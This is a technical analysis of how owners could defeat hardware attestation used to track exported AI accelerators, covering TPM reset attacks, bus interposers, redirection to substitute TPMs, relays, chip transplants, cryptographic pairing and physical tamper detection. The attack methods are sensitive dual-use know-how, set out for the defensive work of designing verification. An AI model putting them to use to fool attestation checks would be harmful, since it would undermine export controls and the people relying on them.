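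TPM reset attacks are weaker evidence about Nvidia's eRoTs. An eRoT reports on the flash memory it protects, and probably reads that memory itself instead of accepting hashes from the processor. Restarting it would presumably just make it read the same flash again. To get a false report, the owner would have to change what the eRoT reads, for example by connecting it to a flash chip that holds the expected firmware. The owner controls the wires to the flash as well as the reset wire.

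### A marker that disappears on reset

If the owner can always reset the TPM, the remaining option is to make the reset detectable. The Linux kernel documentation's *TPM Security* describes one approach. A TPM has an internal random value, called the null seed, that changes at every reset. Linux derives a key from this seed early in boot and uses it to protect its later communication with the TPM. If someone resets the TPM after that, the old key stops working and the communication fails.

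The Linux kernel's *tpm* change of August 2025 switched this defence off by default. Sakkinen (2025), in *Re*, a message to the developers' mailing list that October, records the argument that followed. Jarkko Sakkinen, who sends the TPM code to Linus Torvalds for inclusion in Linux, had called the null seed an extremely bad idea. James Bottomley replied that it was the only way to detect a reset, which he considered the simplest attack for anyone with access to the bus. Sakkinen then looked for a security flaw in the method and found none, only that it reduced performance. He kept it off by default but said he would probably turn it on for school computers, because some pupils are capable of hacking them.

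The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026) proposes a defence that starts earlier and that a remote verifier can check. It requires the processor to have an internal root of trust that derives its keys by DICE, the standard Nvidia also uses for its eRoTs:

early key = D(processor's secret, firmware record)

late key = D(processor's secret, firmware record ‖ constant)

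Here D is a one-way derivation, and the constant can be any fixed value. In simplified form, the defence works like this:

1. The processor starts, and its root of trust measures the early boot code and makes the early key available to it.
2. The early boot code creates a marker in the TPM's storage. The TPM erases the marker whenever it restarts, and only someone who can use the early key can create it again.
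3. The early boot code adds the constant to the firmware record. The root of trust now provides only the late key, and won't provide the early one again until the processor restarts.
4. The rest of the system starts, with access to the late key alone.

If the owner restarts the TPM after that, the marker disappears and the software now running can't replace it. The owner could also restart the processor to get the early key back, but the early boot code would then run again and make a new, accurate record. The marker also handles the case where the reboot counter failed, because if the TPM is off while the early boot code runs, the code has nowhere to put the marker.

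The group would prefer the verifier to rely only on measurements held in the processor's own root of trust, which a TPM reset can't affect. The marker is its second choice, for measurements that still have to go to the TPM. The document is a draft for public review, dated 28 May 2026, and tells readers not to design products from it yet.

In an AI server, this processor would normally be the CPU, since the TPM usually records the CPU's start-up. The marker could therefore protect a record that lists the GPUs' start-up code, if the server keeps one, but it wouldn't tie the TPM to the GPUs directly. A decoy with a suitable processor could also create a valid marker using that processor's early key. The verifier could detect this only if it knew which processor's key to expect.

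## Intercepting or redirecting the traffic between a TPM and its processor

In a reset attack, an attacker erases a TPM's true boot record and writes a false one. An attacker who controls the wires between the TPM and the processor can skip the reset, because they can falsify each entry before it reaches the TPM.

Engineers call a set of wires like this a bus. The TPM standard permits three kinds, LPC, SPI and I2C, according to Henri Nurmi's article for the security company WithSecure. On all three, the processor sends short commands and the TPM replies. This exchange is the TPM's only source of information about the computer and the processor's only source of information about the TPM.

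Neither chip normally proves its identity to the other. They can set up an authenticated session, in which each message carries a cryptographic check, but the standard makes this optional for many commands, including the one that adds a hash to the boot record. In *TPM Genie*, Boone (2018) surveyed the software that communicates with TPMs and found that developers had left out the session wherever the standard made it optional. Linux later added this kind of protection, then turned it off by default in 2025.

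### Neither chip can identify the other

As in the reset example, a server starts an altered operating system with hash X instead of the approved one with hash S, after the firmware has brought the register to the value a. The processor then sends X, which should produce H(a ‖ X). An interposer is a device placed on the wires between two chips that reads or alters their traffic. If it replaces X with S on the way, the TPM computes

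H(a ‖ S)

which is exactly what the verifier wants to see. The TPM hasn't restarted, so a marker that disappears on reset would still be in place.

The processor doesn't reliably verify the TPM either. Boone points out that a determined attacker could replace the TPM with an emulator, a device or program that imitates it, and that the computer's software might never detect the change. The processor can request the TPM's manufacturer and model, but an emulator can return the same values. The endorsement key's certificate would be much harder to fake, but Boone's team couldn't find any driver that checked it before using the TPM.

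In *TPM is not the holy way*, Forgette (2022) showed that a TPM can work with a computer other than its own. Forgette emulated a computer in software and connected it to the host machine's TPM 2.0, which responded as it would to a physical computer. A program between the two recorded their messages and could change them, and Forgette used it to replace the TPM's random numbers with zeros.

The demonstration worked without access to the wires, but it required firmware settings that let a computer start from a USB stick without checking the software's signature. A server's owner usually controls those settings. On a Linux system, four of the boot registers showed a change, so a verifier who examined the whole record could have detected this version.

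Forgette's TPM stayed on its motherboard while attesting for a different computer. The last part of the paper explores moving the TPM and hard disk to a third party's motherboard so that the attack no longer depends on the original computer. That is a transplant in the sense used here, though from a PC and not an AI server.

### From Leuven to TPM Genie

Some of the earliest security research on this bus comes from KU Leuven in Belgium. Kursawe, Schellekens and Preneel, in *Analyzing trusted platform communication*, used an IBM ThinkCentre M50, a desktop computer whose Atmel TPM sat on a small plug-in board. The connector's pins were far enough apart to attach a logic analyser easily, an instrument that records digital signals. They sent the TPM a simple query and read the query and the reply off the bus.

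Recording a whole start-up was harder because the computer's firmware travels over the same bus and filled the analyser's memory before most of the TPM's messages arrived. So the team programmed an FPGA to pass on only the traffic meant for the TPM.

The published study covers only listening, though the first trials suggested that the TPM didn't detect active manipulation. Schellekens's doctoral thesis, *Design and Analysis of Trusted Computing Platforms* (2012), dates the work to mid-2005 and reports that it went no further because a wrongly configured FPGA damaged the motherboard. The published study describes the equipment needed as fairly inexpensive, but the thesis calls the analyser fairly expensive.

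The Atmel chip monitored the motherboard's battery to detect its own removal from the PC. Kursawe and colleagues suspected that this check could be fooled but didn't report testing it.

The equipment soon became cheaper. According to Schellekens, Johannes Winter demonstrated a low-cost analyser in 2009, and in 2011 Winter and Kurt Dietrich carried out the first practical attack that altered TPM traffic. Their device could send ordinary commands with the bus address reserved for the processor's most privileged ones. Kauer's remedy for reset attacks had depended on that address being trustworthy. *A hijacker's guide to communication interfaces of the trusted platform module* (Winter and Dietrich, 2013) describes the channel as less secure than the tamper-resistant chip.

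In March 2018, the security consultancy NCC Group released Boone's TPM Genie, which made such an attack available to anyone. It was an interposer based on Arduino, a family of cheap hobbyist circuit boards. Boone describes interposers as low-cost but gives no price. If the TPM plugs into a connector, installing an interposer requires no cutting or desoldering, and Boone estimates that a practised person could do it in seconds.

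TPM Genie replaced hashes on their way to the TPM, which falsified the boot record. An interposer can also attack the computer by altering the TPM's replies. TPM Genie controlled the random numbers that Linux received, and it crashed Linux by changing the stated length of a reply. The crash came from a wider search in which Boone's team found more than 30 memory errors in software that reads TPM replies.

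TPM Genie, the 2018 device, worked only on I2C and lacked explicit support for TPM 2.0. Boone warned that it might be too slow for the faster LPC and SPI buses. Nvidia specifies TPM 2.0 for its GB300 trays, and the Trusted Computing Group notes that boot measurements typically travel over SPI. TPM Genie would therefore probably need a redesign to work on a current AI server.

### Newer machines and faster buses

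Most later experiments have instead tried to steal the key to an encrypted disk. With BitLocker, that key crosses the bus when the computer starts normally, and anyone listening can copy it unless the two chips encrypt their messages.

Tom's Hardware's *BitLocker encryption broken in 43 seconds with sub-$10 Raspberry Pi Pico* describes the best-known case, in which a YouTuber called stacksmashing read the key in 43 seconds with a device that cost less than $10. The target was unusually convenient, however. Hackaday's *Beating BitLocker in 43 seconds* (2024) explains that it was a Lenovo laptop about ten years old, whose motherboard still had the contacts for an unused connector.

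Newer laptops are vulnerable too. In February 2024 a researcher read the key from the SPI bus of an eleventh-generation Lenovo X1 Carbon running Windows 11, according to Tom's Hardware's *BitLocker key sniffing is still possible on modern Windows 11 laptops*. The security firm NVISO used a Dell Latitude E5470 in *Wake up and smell the BitLocker keys* (2024) because it considered that model's TPM arrangement typical of corporate laptops. The blog post *TPM sniffing* quotes another team that needed less than 30 minutes and no soldering on a laptop with otherwise strong settings.

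Bureau Veritas Cybersecurity's *TPM Sniffing Attacks Against Non-Bitlocker Targets* describes such attacks as inherent to the design of separate TPMs, because the chip has to share a bus with whatever uses it. Encryption can help if manufacturers implement it correctly. In February 2026, *CVE-2026-0714*, a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reported that certain Moxa industrial computers exposed their disk keys on the SPI bus. Moxa added encryption, but NIST's *CVE-2026-9266 Detail* reported in June that an omission in the new firmware left the keys without effective protection.

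An accelerator's owner would gain little from stealing a disk key this way, since they already have the key to their own disk. The experiments mainly show that people can reach the wires, even on machines whose TPM isn't a plug-in module. INCIBE stresses that the Moxa attack requires possession of the device and plenty of time, both of which a smuggler has.

Falsifying a boot record is harder than stealing a disk key, because the interposer has to change messages as they pass. The closest recent evidence that this is possible at modern speeds is *Hello Again* (November 2026), a paper about attacks on Windows login PINs. The researchers built a custom interposer for the SPI bus of a Framework Laptop 13. They had to deal with high clock speeds, electrical limitations and differences between manufacturers, and they call the effort non-trivial.

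The experiment targeted a flash memory chip, not a TPM, so it is less relevant to TPMs but more relevant to eRoTs. An interposer might be able to supply an eRoT with the expected firmware while its flash held something else. On Hopper and Blackwell, though, the GPU would still reject firmware without Nvidia's signature, so the owner would gain less than from sending false data to a TPM.

### How hard the wires are to reach

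Even a soldered chip may leave its wires exposed. Schellekens recounts how a researcher named Huang tapped a bus inside Microsoft's original Xbox by soldering a circuit to the copper tracks on the board. That bus was 8 bits wide and transferred data 400 million times a second, compared with 4 bits and 33 million times for LPC:

(8 × 400 million) ÷ (4 × 33 million) ≈ 24

Huang's bus was about 24 times as fast as LPC, and he still listened to it cheaply. He didn't alter the traffic, which would have been harder.

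Packages with hidden contacts make interception harder. Some Broadcom network controllers had a TPM inside a BGA package, and Schellekens thought it nearly impossible to insert an interposer there. But an attacker might still be able to listen at the pins of another chip on the same bus. Boone recommends soldering the TPM down, gluing it with underfill and burying the bus inside the circuit board. He would prefer to put the TPM inside the processor's package, where an attacker would have to open the silicon to reach the wires.

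### Sending the measurements to a substitute TPM

A protected session exposes simple tampering because the processor's software can detect that a command didn't reach the TPM as sent. The Trusted Computing Group's draft guidance from May 2026 describes a way around this, which it calls redirection. The attacker adds a second TPM, possibly an emulated one, and switches the processor's connection between it and the original TPM.

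The basic version affects one boot stage. The server runs an altered bootloader, and its real measurement goes to the substitute TPM, which accepts it. The attacker sends the genuine TPM the measurement of the approved bootloader instead, so the genuine TPM records a bootloader that never ran. By the time the altered bootloader is running, the processor is connected to the genuine TPM again. Every command reached a TPM, so the software has no sign that anything was wrong.

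The second version of the attack works even if the processor records the TPM's identity at first contact to show a verifier which TPM received the measurements. The genuine TPM receives the early measurements, so the processor records the right identity. The attacker switches to the substitute only when the bootloader measures the kernel, the core of the operating system, and switches back once the altered kernel is running. The draft therefore requires each later stage to confirm that it is still connected to the same TPM.

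The draft presents redirection as a threat to design against but doesn't report a demonstration. Forgette's experiment and TPM Genie show that parts of the attack are feasible, but neither switched a computer between two TPMs during a protected start-up.

Whether redirection helps an owner hide that GPUs have been sent elsewhere depends on what the verifier uses the boot record for. Suppose the verifier relies on an approved inventory program to count the server's GPUs, and on the TPM's boot record to confirm that this program is running. By redirecting the traffic, the owner could run an altered program that always reports eight GPUs while the boot record shows the approved one. If the verifier required signatures from the GPUs themselves, a false inventory wouldn't help.

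According to the draft, some server boards already have programmable chips, such as FPGAs, between the processor and the TPM. Manufacturers use them to connect other components. An attacker who gained control of one remotely might be able to turn it into an interposer.

An owner already has physical access to the server, so the advantage of this attack would be scale. Someone who had written a malicious configuration for one server model could perhaps install it on a thousand servers over the network. The draft doesn't say which servers have this arrangement. A server might also check the logic itself. In Nvidia's GB200 switch tray, for instance, an external root of trust attests to an FPGA's firmware, although Nvidia doesn't say whether that FPGA is on the TPM's bus. The draft assumes that an attacker with physical access can get past external roots of trust that protect the processor's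 firmware.

### Interception compared with a transplant

An owner would use a transplant to physically separate a key from the compute, and interception to make a key sign a false description of the computer around it. The table also includes a relay, in which the owner moves the security chip away with the accelerators and a machine at the approved address forwards the verifier's challenges to the chip.

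| | Transplant | Interposer at the approved site | Relay to a chip abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stays at the approved address | Security chip on a decoy board | TPM on its original board | A machine that forwards messages |
| Original board | Loses its security chip | Intact if the TPM plugs in | Intact |
| Main limit on scale | Chips lost in removal, and a decoy for each | A device for each TPM and a design for each server model | A network connection |
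| Would a delay-based check notice? | No | No | Yes, if it knows the chip's normal signing time |

Whether an owner can use interception alone depends on where the TPM is. The owner of a DGX H100 could send away the GPU tray, leave the TPM on the motherboard tray, and use an interposer to hide any change in the boot record. On a Lenovo server with a GB200-NVL4 board, the TPM plugs into the same board as the GPUs. If the owner wants the board in Shenzhen and the TPM in Kuala Lumpur, someone has to unplug the TPM, so interception can only supplement the transplant.

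An emulated TPM could also help with the accelerator's half of a transplant by replacing the TPM that was removed. This often wouldn't be necessary, because a server will usually accept an ordinary replacement TPM. An eRoT would be much harder to imitate on boards where it must approve the GPU's firmware before the GPU starts, and nobody appears to have published an attempt.

Interception is less risky for the hardware than transplanting the chip. Someone who damages an interposer or connects it badly can usually try again, because the identity key is still safe in its chip, whereas a failed transplant of a soldered chip usually destroys the identity. This advantage mostly disappears for plug-in TPMs because neither method needs heat.

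An interposer takes more work after installation than a transplanted TPM does. It has to be present every time the server starts, and its false values must be updated whenever new firmware changes the values the verifier accepts. A TPM moved to a second server of the same model gets the right values from an ordinary start-up. The cheap devices in the laptop experiments only listened to the traffic, so their prices aren't a fair guide to the cost of an interposer. There is no published price for an interposer that can falsify the boot record of a current AI server.

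A delay-based check would miss an interposer beside the TPM because the TPM is at the approved address, as it is after a transplant, and the interposer adds very little delay to a slow process. Schellekens notes that a TPM can take several hundred milliseconds to produce a signature, so the computer typically won't detect the extra time.

A relay is more exposed. Sending a challenge from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen and back takes at least 17 milliseconds, which is small compared with one TPM signature but adds up over repeated challenges. With the 200 challenges that Fink and colleagues used in their timing experiment, the extra delay would be at least

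200 × 17 milliseconds = 3.4 seconds

That is far more than the few milliseconds by which their TPM's timings differ, so it should stand out if the verifier has earlier timings for the same TPM and the network is reasonably steady. Without those timings, the verifier can't tell a distant TPM from a slow one.

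## Pairing the chip with its die so that a swap is noticed

A transplant works when the verifier can identify the security chip but not the processor beside it. Pairing is meant to supply the missing information. A manufacturer can pair two parts by keeping a signed record of which ones it put together. It can also pair them cryptographically, so that the chips use their keys to show that they are connected.

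### The manufacturer's list of parts

The standard record is a platform certificate. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Platform Certificate Profile* (2026) describes it as a statement that a specific computer contains one or more unique roots of trust, such as a particular TPM, and a specific set of components. The certificate can list each component's manufacturer, model and serial number. If someone legitimately replaces a part, a "delta" certificate can record the change.

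A TPM's certificate shows that the TPM is genuine but not which device it belongs in. The Trusted Computing Group's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025) treats checking that the expected TPM is in the expected device as a separate problem, and refers readers to the platform certificate for a solution. The platform certificate can include the serial number of the TPM's endorsement certificate, so a verifier can tell when a server has the wrong TPM.

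This helps a company that has just bought a server check whether anyone replaced parts during delivery. The company reads the serial numbers with its own software and has no reason to falsify the results.

A smuggler's decoy has the right TPM, so that entry on the list matches. The verifier then has to check the other entries, including the GPUs. If software on the decoy reads out the serial numbers, the owner can alter it to report the numbers the verifier expects, which are in the certificate. The TPM can sign the read-out, but its signature would show only that the host sent it those numbers.

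Requiring an approved inventory program doesn't solve this, because the owner can falsify the boot record meant to show which program is running. A platform certificate is therefore good at detecting a substitute TPM but poor at detecting a genuine one in the wrong machine.

Nobody appears to have published a case of an owner falsifying an accelerator inventory. The closest documented case involves counterfeit network switches, which passed an authenticity check because the counterfeiters controlled the software that performed it.

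### Counterfeit Cisco switches

In autumn 2019, an IT company found that some of its Cisco switches had failed after a software upgrade. The security company F-Secure compared two of them, both counterfeits of the Catalyst 2960-X series, with a genuine switch (Janushkevich 2020, *The Fake Cisco*).

The switch's main software tests at every start whether Cisco made the hardware. The start-up log calls this test "ACT2 Authentication", after Cisco's anti-counterfeiting chip. On the counterfeit that still worked, the software stored in flash was identical to Cisco's official release, so the counterfeiters must have interfered after it was loaded. Janushkevich's team reconstructed how:

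1. A security core inside the switch's processor read its own firmware twice from a small memory chip, once to check the signature and once to run it. An added circuit on the wires changed some bytes during the second reading.
2. The altered firmware accepted a boot program that the counterfeiters had also altered.
3. The boot program loaded Cisco's genuine software and checked its signature, then changed a few instructions in memory so that the authenticity test reported success.

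The upgrade almost certainly overwrote the altered boot program. The switch then failed the unmodified test and displayed a warning that it might not be a Cisco product. Janushkevich doesn't report that anyone had broken an authentication chip. The counterfeiters had defeated the host's check by rewriting the software that acted on the result.

The added circuit was an interposer, and it worked in switches that a company had bought and installed. One switch had it on a small extra board connected by wires. The makers of the other had redesigned the circuit board to include it, which Janushkevich considers a large investment. An AI server is worth far more than a switch, so a smuggling network could afford similar work. However, the bus in these switches was slow and fairly simple to intercept.

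At start-up, the switches also displayed an inventory of their parts' serial numbers, which the team compared with the labels. A mismatch suggested that someone had replaced a part. But the inventory data was stored in the same flash chip as the altered boot program, so a counterfeiter who could rewrite the program could probably have rewritten the inventory too.

A remote verifier has an advantage over Cisco's test because the owner can't alter software on the verifier's computer. It loses this advantage if it accepts the result of a test that the owner's server ran on itself.

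### The disc drive in the Xbox 360

A cryptographic pairing requires a response computed with a secret key, so an owner can't make one up. Microsoft's Xbox 360 games console, released in 2005, is a long-running test of this idea against people who owned the hardware.

The console's processor could check the signature on a game's code, but only the disc drive could tell an original disc from a copy. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2025) explain in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on circuit boards, that each drive shared a secret key with its console's processor and used it to encrypt the anti-piracy data they exchanged. iFixit's repair guide *Xbox 360 Motherboard Replacement* calls the drive and motherboard "married". A drive from another console would play DVDs but not games.

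The pairing therefore did notice a simple swap. To get around it, people had to learn the key or change the firmware of the drive that already had it, and Harrison and colleagues describe how they managed this on one version of the drive after another:

| Drive, in rough order of release | Weakness |
|---|---|
| An early model | Stored the key unencrypted in a separate flash chip and accepted altered firmware |
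| Another early model | Accepted altered firmware in a factory mode |
| Model with flash inside the controller's package | Sent out its key after an unusual start-up |
| Its successor | Sent out its key over a different connection |
| Model with no way to request the key | Could be forced into a maintenance mode that revealed its memory |
| Next model | Had no effective protection |
| Model with write protection wired inside the package | People drilled into the package to cut the wire |
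| Later model | Kept its key secret, but some consoles' processors revealed their copy |
| Final model | None known when paired with the final processor design |

The drilling had to be precise, but companies sold kits to help inexperienced people position the drill. An attack that sounds awkward may therefore still be practical.

In most of these attacks, the drive either revealed its key or ran false firmware while still holding the right key. None of them broke the check that compared the keys. *Xbox 360*, a detailed guide to the console's design, notes that the console's most privileged software accepted the drive's assessment of a disc without checking it. The pairing identified the drive but didn't show that its firmware was genuine.

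Because both chips held the same secret, breaking either one was also enough to defeat the pairing. After Microsoft secured the drive, people who had broken into the processor could still read the key there and copy it to a drive with altered firmware. The attacks ended only when Microsoft had secured both chips.

A strict check can also punish honest owners. GamesIndustry.biz's *Tech Focus* reports that Microsoft banned some consoles from its online service after wrongly concluding that their drives had been modified, and later lifted the bans. A tracking scheme would need a way to correct similar mistakes, especially after repairs.

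### How the 2026 draft pairs a processor with a TPM

Two chips can authenticate each other without a shared secret if each has its own key pair and the other's public key. Someone who breaks into one chip then doesn't learn the other's private key.

Engineers have been working towards this kind of pairing for TPMs for several years. *Protecting TPM Commands from Active Interposers*, a 2022 talk at the Open Source Firmware Conference, proposed using DICE keys in the processor to protect its connection to the TPM. According to the abstract, the equipment needed to attack a TPM on a modern server costs less than $30, though the abstract doesn't specify the server.

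The Trusted Computing Group's May 2026 draft, which also contains the defence against TPM resets, develops the idea in detail. The group's earlier guidance covered protecting secrets on the bus. The new draft also covers an attacker who replaces the processor's start-up firmware. A fixed secret available to that firmware wouldn't be enough, because the replacement firmware could use it too.

The processor's internal root of trust therefore uses its DICE keys on behalf of the firmware, so the firmware never handles a private key. In simplified form, the pairing works like this:

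1. The root of trust derives a key for the processor. A chain of certificates links the key to the processor's manufacturer.
2. The root of trust measures the start-up firmware and adds the result to its record.
3. The firmware gets the TPM's public identity key and adds a hash of it to the record. The root of trust then derives a new key for the processor and includes the TPM's hash in the new key's certificate.
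4. The firmware uses the new key to open an encrypted session with the TPM. If anyone drops or alters a message, the firmware ends the session and gives up the key until the next restart.
5. A remote verifier examines the evidence from both chips and decides whether they belong together.

The third step creates the link. If U is the processor's secret, F is the firmware record and T is the TPM's public key, the processor's new key is

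k = D(U, F ‖ H(T))

where D is a one-way derivation and H is a hash function. A different TPM changes T and a different processor changes U, so either swap produces a different key. The certificate for k also shows the verifier which TPM the processor found.

For processors and TPMs that can't use SPDM, the draft offers a stopgap in which the firmware uses the TPM's public key to encrypt a starting value for the session. Only the TPM with the matching private key can then take part.

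The draft lets a TPM open a session with any processor, so the verifier has to notice if it's the wrong one. The verifier does this with the platform certificate, which can list the processor's identity alongside the TPM's. The certificate is much more useful here than in an inventory check, because the verifier compares it with signed evidence instead of a read-out from the owner's software.

Suppose the manufacturer registered processor A with TPM T, and the owner leaves T on a decoy in Kuala Lumpur:

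| Arrangement | Pair in the evidence | Does it match the record? |
|---|---|---|
| Original server | A and T | Yes |
| Decoy with processor B | B and T | No |
| Original server in Shenzhen with substitute TPM T′ | A and T′ | No |
| Decoy that provides only T's signature | T alone | Cannot be checked |

A verifier has to reject the last case, a plain TPM signature, just as it rejects the two mismatches. Otherwise the owner can bypass the pairing.

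### A tracking key that needs its processor

The draft also allows a stronger arrangement, in which the TPM restricts the tracking key so that it works only for a processor that can use k. A TPM moved to a decoy would then be unable to sign with that key. The Trusted Computing Group doesn't discuss export tracking, but its list of threats includes someone stealing a TPM and sending it commands elsewhere.

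This would address the weakness that makes a transplant possible, because having the security chip would no longer be enough to use the tracking key. The TPM's endorsement key wouldn't have the same protection, so the verifier would have to ask for the restricted key specifically.

The processor's key, however, depends on its start-up firmware, so a firmware update changes k and makes the restricted key unusable. The draft leaves moving TPM keys across updates out of scope. A tracking authority would have to register a new key after each update or find a safe way to transfer the old one, and an owner might try to exploit that procedure.

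### What a correct pair leaves open

In the draft, the processor paired with the TPM is typically a server's CPU or management controller, not the compute die that an export official wants to find. If the owner of a DGX H100 removed the GPU tray and the server still started, the CPU and TPM would still match. A pairing is useful for tracking only if it includes the GPUs, either directly or through signatures from their own keys.

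Even a pairing with the right die wouldn't show that the two chips were close together. An encrypted session prevents anyone on the wires from reading or changing messages, but it doesn't limit how far the messages travel. In principle, an owner could carry them over a network between a TPM in Kuala Lumpur and its processor in Shenzhen, and the evidence would still correctly show A and T. Nobody appears to have demonstrated this, and the processor might time out waiting for a response during start-up.

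Whether a timing check would catch such an arrangement depends on the key the verifier uses. An ordinary TPM key could sign in Kuala Lumpur without contacting Shenzhen, so there would be no extra delay. With a restricted key, the challenge would have to go to the processor in Shenzhen, back to the TPM, to the processor again with the signature, and finally back to Kuala Lumpur:

4 × 2,500 km ÷ 300,000 km/s ≈ 33 milliseconds

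The owner would do better to send the TPM to Shenzhen too and relay the challenge, which adds only about 17 milliseconds. A restricted key therefore removes a transplant's advantage over an ordinary relay.

This assumes that only the processor can use the session. The draft lets start-up firmware pass the session's secrets to later software, and it treats some attacks that read secrets from the processor's memory as out of scope. An owner has more opportunity than most adversaries to attempt those attacks.

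In its draft, the Trusted Computing Group also excludes attacks that open either chip's package, steal the TPM's internal seeds or steal the processor's DICE secret. Someone who stole the DICE secret could make a cheap device imitate the processor, and the decoy would appear to contain the correct pair. The group also excludes unknown bugs in approved code and assumes that the processor's measurements reflect the code that actually runs. The processor in the Cisco switches checked one version of its firmware and ran another. A similar flaw in an AI server's processor could produce a correct measurement of code that wasn't running.

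The draft is still out for public review, and no AI server is publicly known to use its scheme. So the draft is better evidence of what engineers think a sound pairing requires than of how well any current server is protected.

### Whether the tracking key should stay off the die

Cryptographic pairing can reveal a missing die only if the die has a key that the verifier can recognise. A separate chip can't substitute for that key, because it would again be attesting to a die it can't identify. Once the die has its own key, the verifier could skip the separate chip and challenge the die directly.

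Chip designers are already adding such identities for other reasons. Microsoft's *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security* describes Caliptra, a root of trust that gives a chip a unique cryptographic identity consistent with DICE and measures the chip's security configuration. When Microsoft (2020) announced Pluton, a security processor built into CPUs, it said Pluton would give the CPU an identity that Cerberus, Microsoft's separate security chip, could still attest.

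The Trusted Computing Group supports keeping a separate TPM because it offers advanced features that the internal root of trust may lack, such as storing data and keys under detailed rules about who may use them. Those features are a good reason for a server to have a TPM, but signing a location challenge doesn't require any of them.

A government might prefer a separate chip from another manufacturer to avoid depending entirely on the GPU's designer. Two independent keys would help against an outsider who had stolen one of them, but less against an owner who has extracted the die's key, because the owner also has the separate chip and can put both identities on the decoy. A separate chip is easier to replace if its cryptography becomes obsolete, but its link to the die would still depend on the die's older key.

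The separate chip may also be easier to reach over the management network, but it could forward the GPU's signature instead of sending its own. Hopper and Blackwell GPUs already have keys on the die, so there is little reason for a tracking scheme to rely on the separate chip's key instead.

Ampere cards are the difficult case because there is more reason to use the CEC1712 for tracking, but no evident way to pair it cryptographically with the GPU. Only an inspection or some physical trace of a move could show whether the chip was still with its original GPU.

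## Physical protection and fingerprints that reveal a moved chip

A security chip moved to another board can still sign a challenge correctly, so some defences rely on physical evidence of the move. An inspector could examine the board for signs of rework, or a sensor could detect someone opening the server. It may also be possible to recognise the compute die from physical variations in its silicon, without relying on a key.

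### One-time and continuous checks

In their review of circuit-board attacks for the 2025 USENIX Security conference, Harrison and colleagues distinguish between offline and online detection. Offline detection is a one-time check, such as measuring or photographing the board. Online detection runs continuously once installed and activated. A one-time check can catch tampering that happened before delivery, because the customer can examine the board on arrival, but it doesn't operate while an attacker has the board, which is when a transplant takes place.

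A later one-time check could still reveal a transplant, because the decoy stays altered. But the original board would be abroad, so the inspector could examine only the decoy. The inspector would immediately spot a board with no GPU, but a scrap board of the right model with a dead GPU attached would be much more convincing.

Harrison and colleagues also complain that researchers test detection methods on ad hoc cases. One team might add a resistor and another remove a capacitor, and each reports how many of its own alterations it detected. Few studies measure how much a realistic attack disturbs a board, so a perfect score may mean only that the alterations were easy to find. The reviewers also knew of no comprehensive study of how the environment or manufacturing differences affect the measurements. They expect that detecting a chip's move to another board will require different sensing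 methods from detecting a probe on a wire. None of the experiments described below tested a security chip moved to a decoy.

### Measuring a board's power wiring

The chips on a board get their power through a network of copper, capacitors and voltage regulators. The network's impedance, which is its opposition to alternating current, varies with frequency. Adding or removing a component changes how it varies.

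Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2022), in *PDNPulse*, measured these curves with a vector network analyser, a bench instrument that sends signals into a circuit at many frequencies and records what comes back. They compared each board's curve with those of genuine boards, and treated a large enough difference as an alarm. The samples were small:

| Board | Boards tested | Alteration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
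| Custom microprocessor board | 4 | Added chip or resistor | All detected, no false alarms |
| Arduino Due | 5 genuine, 5 altered | Added circuits | All detected, no false alarms |
| PYNQ-Z1 | 5, of which 2 altered | Recycled main chip | All detected, no false alarms |
| PYNQ-Z2 | 5, of which 2 altered | Recycled main chip | Errors with a single alarm threshold |
| PC motherboard | 7 from two production lines | Different transistor | All detected, no false alarms |
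| Intel network adapter | 3 genuine, 3 counterfeit | Imitation board | All detected, no false alarms |
| Arduino Uno | 13 official, 26 from other makers | Copied board | All detected, no false alarms |

The errors on the PYNQ-Z2 occurred because genuine chips from different production batches could differ more from each other than from a recycled chip. Recording reference curves for every batch remedies this.

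In a side experiment more relevant to transplants, the team removed the main chip from every PYNQ-Z1 board, soldered it back on and measured again. The difference between the two curves scored between 2.7 and 11.4, against an alarm threshold of 100. An honest repair is therefore unlikely to set off the alarm, but neat soldering leaves almost no trace in this measurement. A genuine security chip on another genuine board of the same model might well pass, because the method finds boards with the wrong parts and a careful decoy has the right ones. Zhu and colleagues state that they didn't design the method to reveal tampering that someone can undo.

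Detection would probably be difficult on accelerator boards. In the team's simulations, it got worse as the number of capacitors increased, and large, high-performance boards need many of them.

A related method measures how a board reflects signals. *PDNPulse* needs genuine boards for comparison, but *Parasitic Circus* (2024) describes an attempt to replace them with a simulation. The researchers fitted one board with different numbers of capacitors and compared each measurement with six simulated versions. The closest simulation was the right one in five of the six cases, but the measurement with seven capacitors was closer to the simulation with five capacitors. Accurate simulation also requires component details that even vendors may not know precisely.

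Reflections can also distinguish aged chips from genuine new ones, according to *Counterfeit Chip Detection using Scattering Parameter Analysis* (2023). This helps catch counterfeiters who sell old chips as new, but it doesn't help detect a transplanted chip, which is genuine and whose age is not misrepresented.

### Photographs and X-rays

Ordinary cameras can quickly record a board's colours, textures and part markings. X-rays can show the connections inside a board and components hidden between its layers. Both methods usually need reference images of a trustworthy board, because legitimate parts vary in appearance and data sheets rarely describe it in enough detail.

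Harrison and colleagues give no detection rates for either method, and they note that researchers still don't know how closely a malicious chip could resemble a genuine one under a camera or X-ray. A transplanted chip is genuine, so its markings will be right. The inspector would have to look for signs of rework, such as leftover flux, misshapen solder joints or disturbed underfill. Factories also rework boards, so these signs would justify further questions but wouldn't prove a transplant.

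Close-up photographs of each board before sale would be a better reference than pictures of a typical board. An inspector could then check whether the chip was still on the same board, perhaps by comparing small irregularities in the surface. A decoy might fail this check however good the soldering was. This is a suggestion, and its accuracy on accelerator boards is unknown.

### A chip that senses its own board

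Mosavirik, Schaumont and Tajik (2023), in *ImpedanceVerif*, moved the measuring instrument into the chip that needs protection. Some of the chip's circuits draw current at a chosen frequency, while others measure how far the supply voltage drops. The impedance at that frequency is roughly

|Z| ≈ |change in voltage ÷ change in current|

The chip repeats this across a range of frequencies and compares the result with a reference stored in the chip while the board was in a trusted place. If the two differ too much, the chip can erase its key. The sensor needs power, so it would not detect the removal itself, but it could measure the decoy's wiring as soon as someone switched the decoy on.

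The researchers tested programmable chips on one family of development boards, at room temperature. Two sets of measurements of an untouched board, taken at different times, differed by at most 1.67 milliohms. Removing three capacitors changed the measurements by up to 3.83 milliohms, removing eight smaller ones by up to 5.95, and adding a resistor by up to 52.08. In their statistical comparison, a single threshold separated all the alterations from normal variation, but the researchers chose it after seeing the results.

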